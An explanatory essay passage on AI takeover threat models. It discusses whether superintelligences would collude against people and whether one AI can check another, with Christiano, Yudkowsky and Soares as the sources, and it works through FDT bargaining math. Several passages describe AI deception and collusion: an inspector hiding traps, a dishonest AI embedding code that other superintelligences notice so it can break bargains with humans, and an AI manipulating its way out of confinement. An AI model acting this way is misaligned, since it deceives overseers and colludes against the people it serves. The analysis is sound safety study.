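Christiano also replies that checks on AI systems don't have to depend on those systems' incentives. A developer can keep training and searching until it finds a system that raises convincing objections to another system's proposals. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if the systems would want to cooperate and the checking that developers can train them to do wouldn't work. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky moves back and forth between these two claims, which hides the fact that his argument depends on both. He adds that he may have misunderstood Yudkowsky, who may have been answering weaker proposals.

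The Kimi experiment gives Christiano some support, because training that scored each attempt separately taught a model to defect against its own copies. But an inspector that reliably reports traps in training, where it has little to gain by staying silent, might not report them when another system can actually offer it half the universe.

Developers also need to be able to recognise a good objection. Christiano thinks this is realistic because checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't judge a plan from a much more capable system, because the plan will rely on facts about the world that they don't know. If he is right, people can't use one superintelligence to check another even if the two never collude.

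### Would the systems agree among themselves?

Before Yudkowsky's 20 superintelligences could shut people out together, they would have to agree on who gets what. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains why they might not agree, even though fighting wastes resources they could have shared. An agent has to choose its strategy before it knows everything about the others, and the best choice given its uncertainty can still lead to a fight.

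In the earlier example of a commitment race, two systems that could each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource ended up fighting 4% of the time. Twenty systems make 190 pairs, and if each pair ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one fight would be over 99.9%. The systems could reduce the risk by negotiating a single agreement, or by using the safe Pareto improvements described earlier. Still, the chance that the coalition would fail is little comfort to people, because a war between superintelligences could be just as bad for them.

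### Would a powerful FDT agent be generous?

In 2022, Soares argued that some people misunderstand logical decision theories when they hope these theories would protect humanity. They reason that FDT agents cooperate with their twins and pay the driver who rescues them, so a powerful AI that followed FDT might leave something for the people who created it. But an FDT agent cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, not because it values cooperation for its own sake. If its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects.

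Suppose people have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips, and they offer to release it in return for half the universe. People are in the inspector's position. Under FDT, the AI should keep its word only if people are more than twice as likely to release it when it would keep its word as when it wouldn't. Soares imagines someone who can't really follow the AI's reasoning but guesses that there is a 50% chance it is honest. This person releases it because a quarter of the universe on average seems better than waiting for the next AI. But they would have released a dishonest AI just as readily, so the AI has no reason to keep its word.

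An honest AI would want people to be able to understand it, but a dishonest one would want even more to look honest. A dishonest AI could include something in its code that people would overlook but another superintelligence would notice. It could then keep its bargains with other superintelligences and break those with people, which is the exclusion Yudkowsky predicts. Soares thinks anyone who understood an AI well enough to bargain with it safely could probably build one that wanted to help people. He also expects that a real superintelligence would manipulate its way out instead of bargaining.

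Threats probably wouldn't work either. Soares expects a powerful FDT agent to ignore them, as it would any other blackmail.

Some critics accept this argument about half the universe but think an AI might still leave people a tiny share. If people asked for only a millionth, they would need to be one part in a million more likely to release an honest AI than a dishonest one. Soares doubts that they could manage even that, because a superintelligence could study how they made their decision and become almost certain that they would have released it whatever it intended.

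A different proposal is to pay the AI. A civilisation that succeeds in building safe AI could simulate worlds in which an unsafe AI takes over. If the simulated AI leaves its people one planet, the civilisation gives it ten real ones. Let q be the probability an AI gives to being in such a simulation. Sparing the planet is then worthwhile if

10 × q > 1 − q

so q has to be above about 9%. A CDT agent that cared about planets outside the simulation would accept the offer too. People would survive because somebody was willing to pay for them, whichever decision theory the AI followed. Soares doubts that enough civilisations will succeed to make the offer worth taking seriously, or that those that do will want to spend their planets this way.
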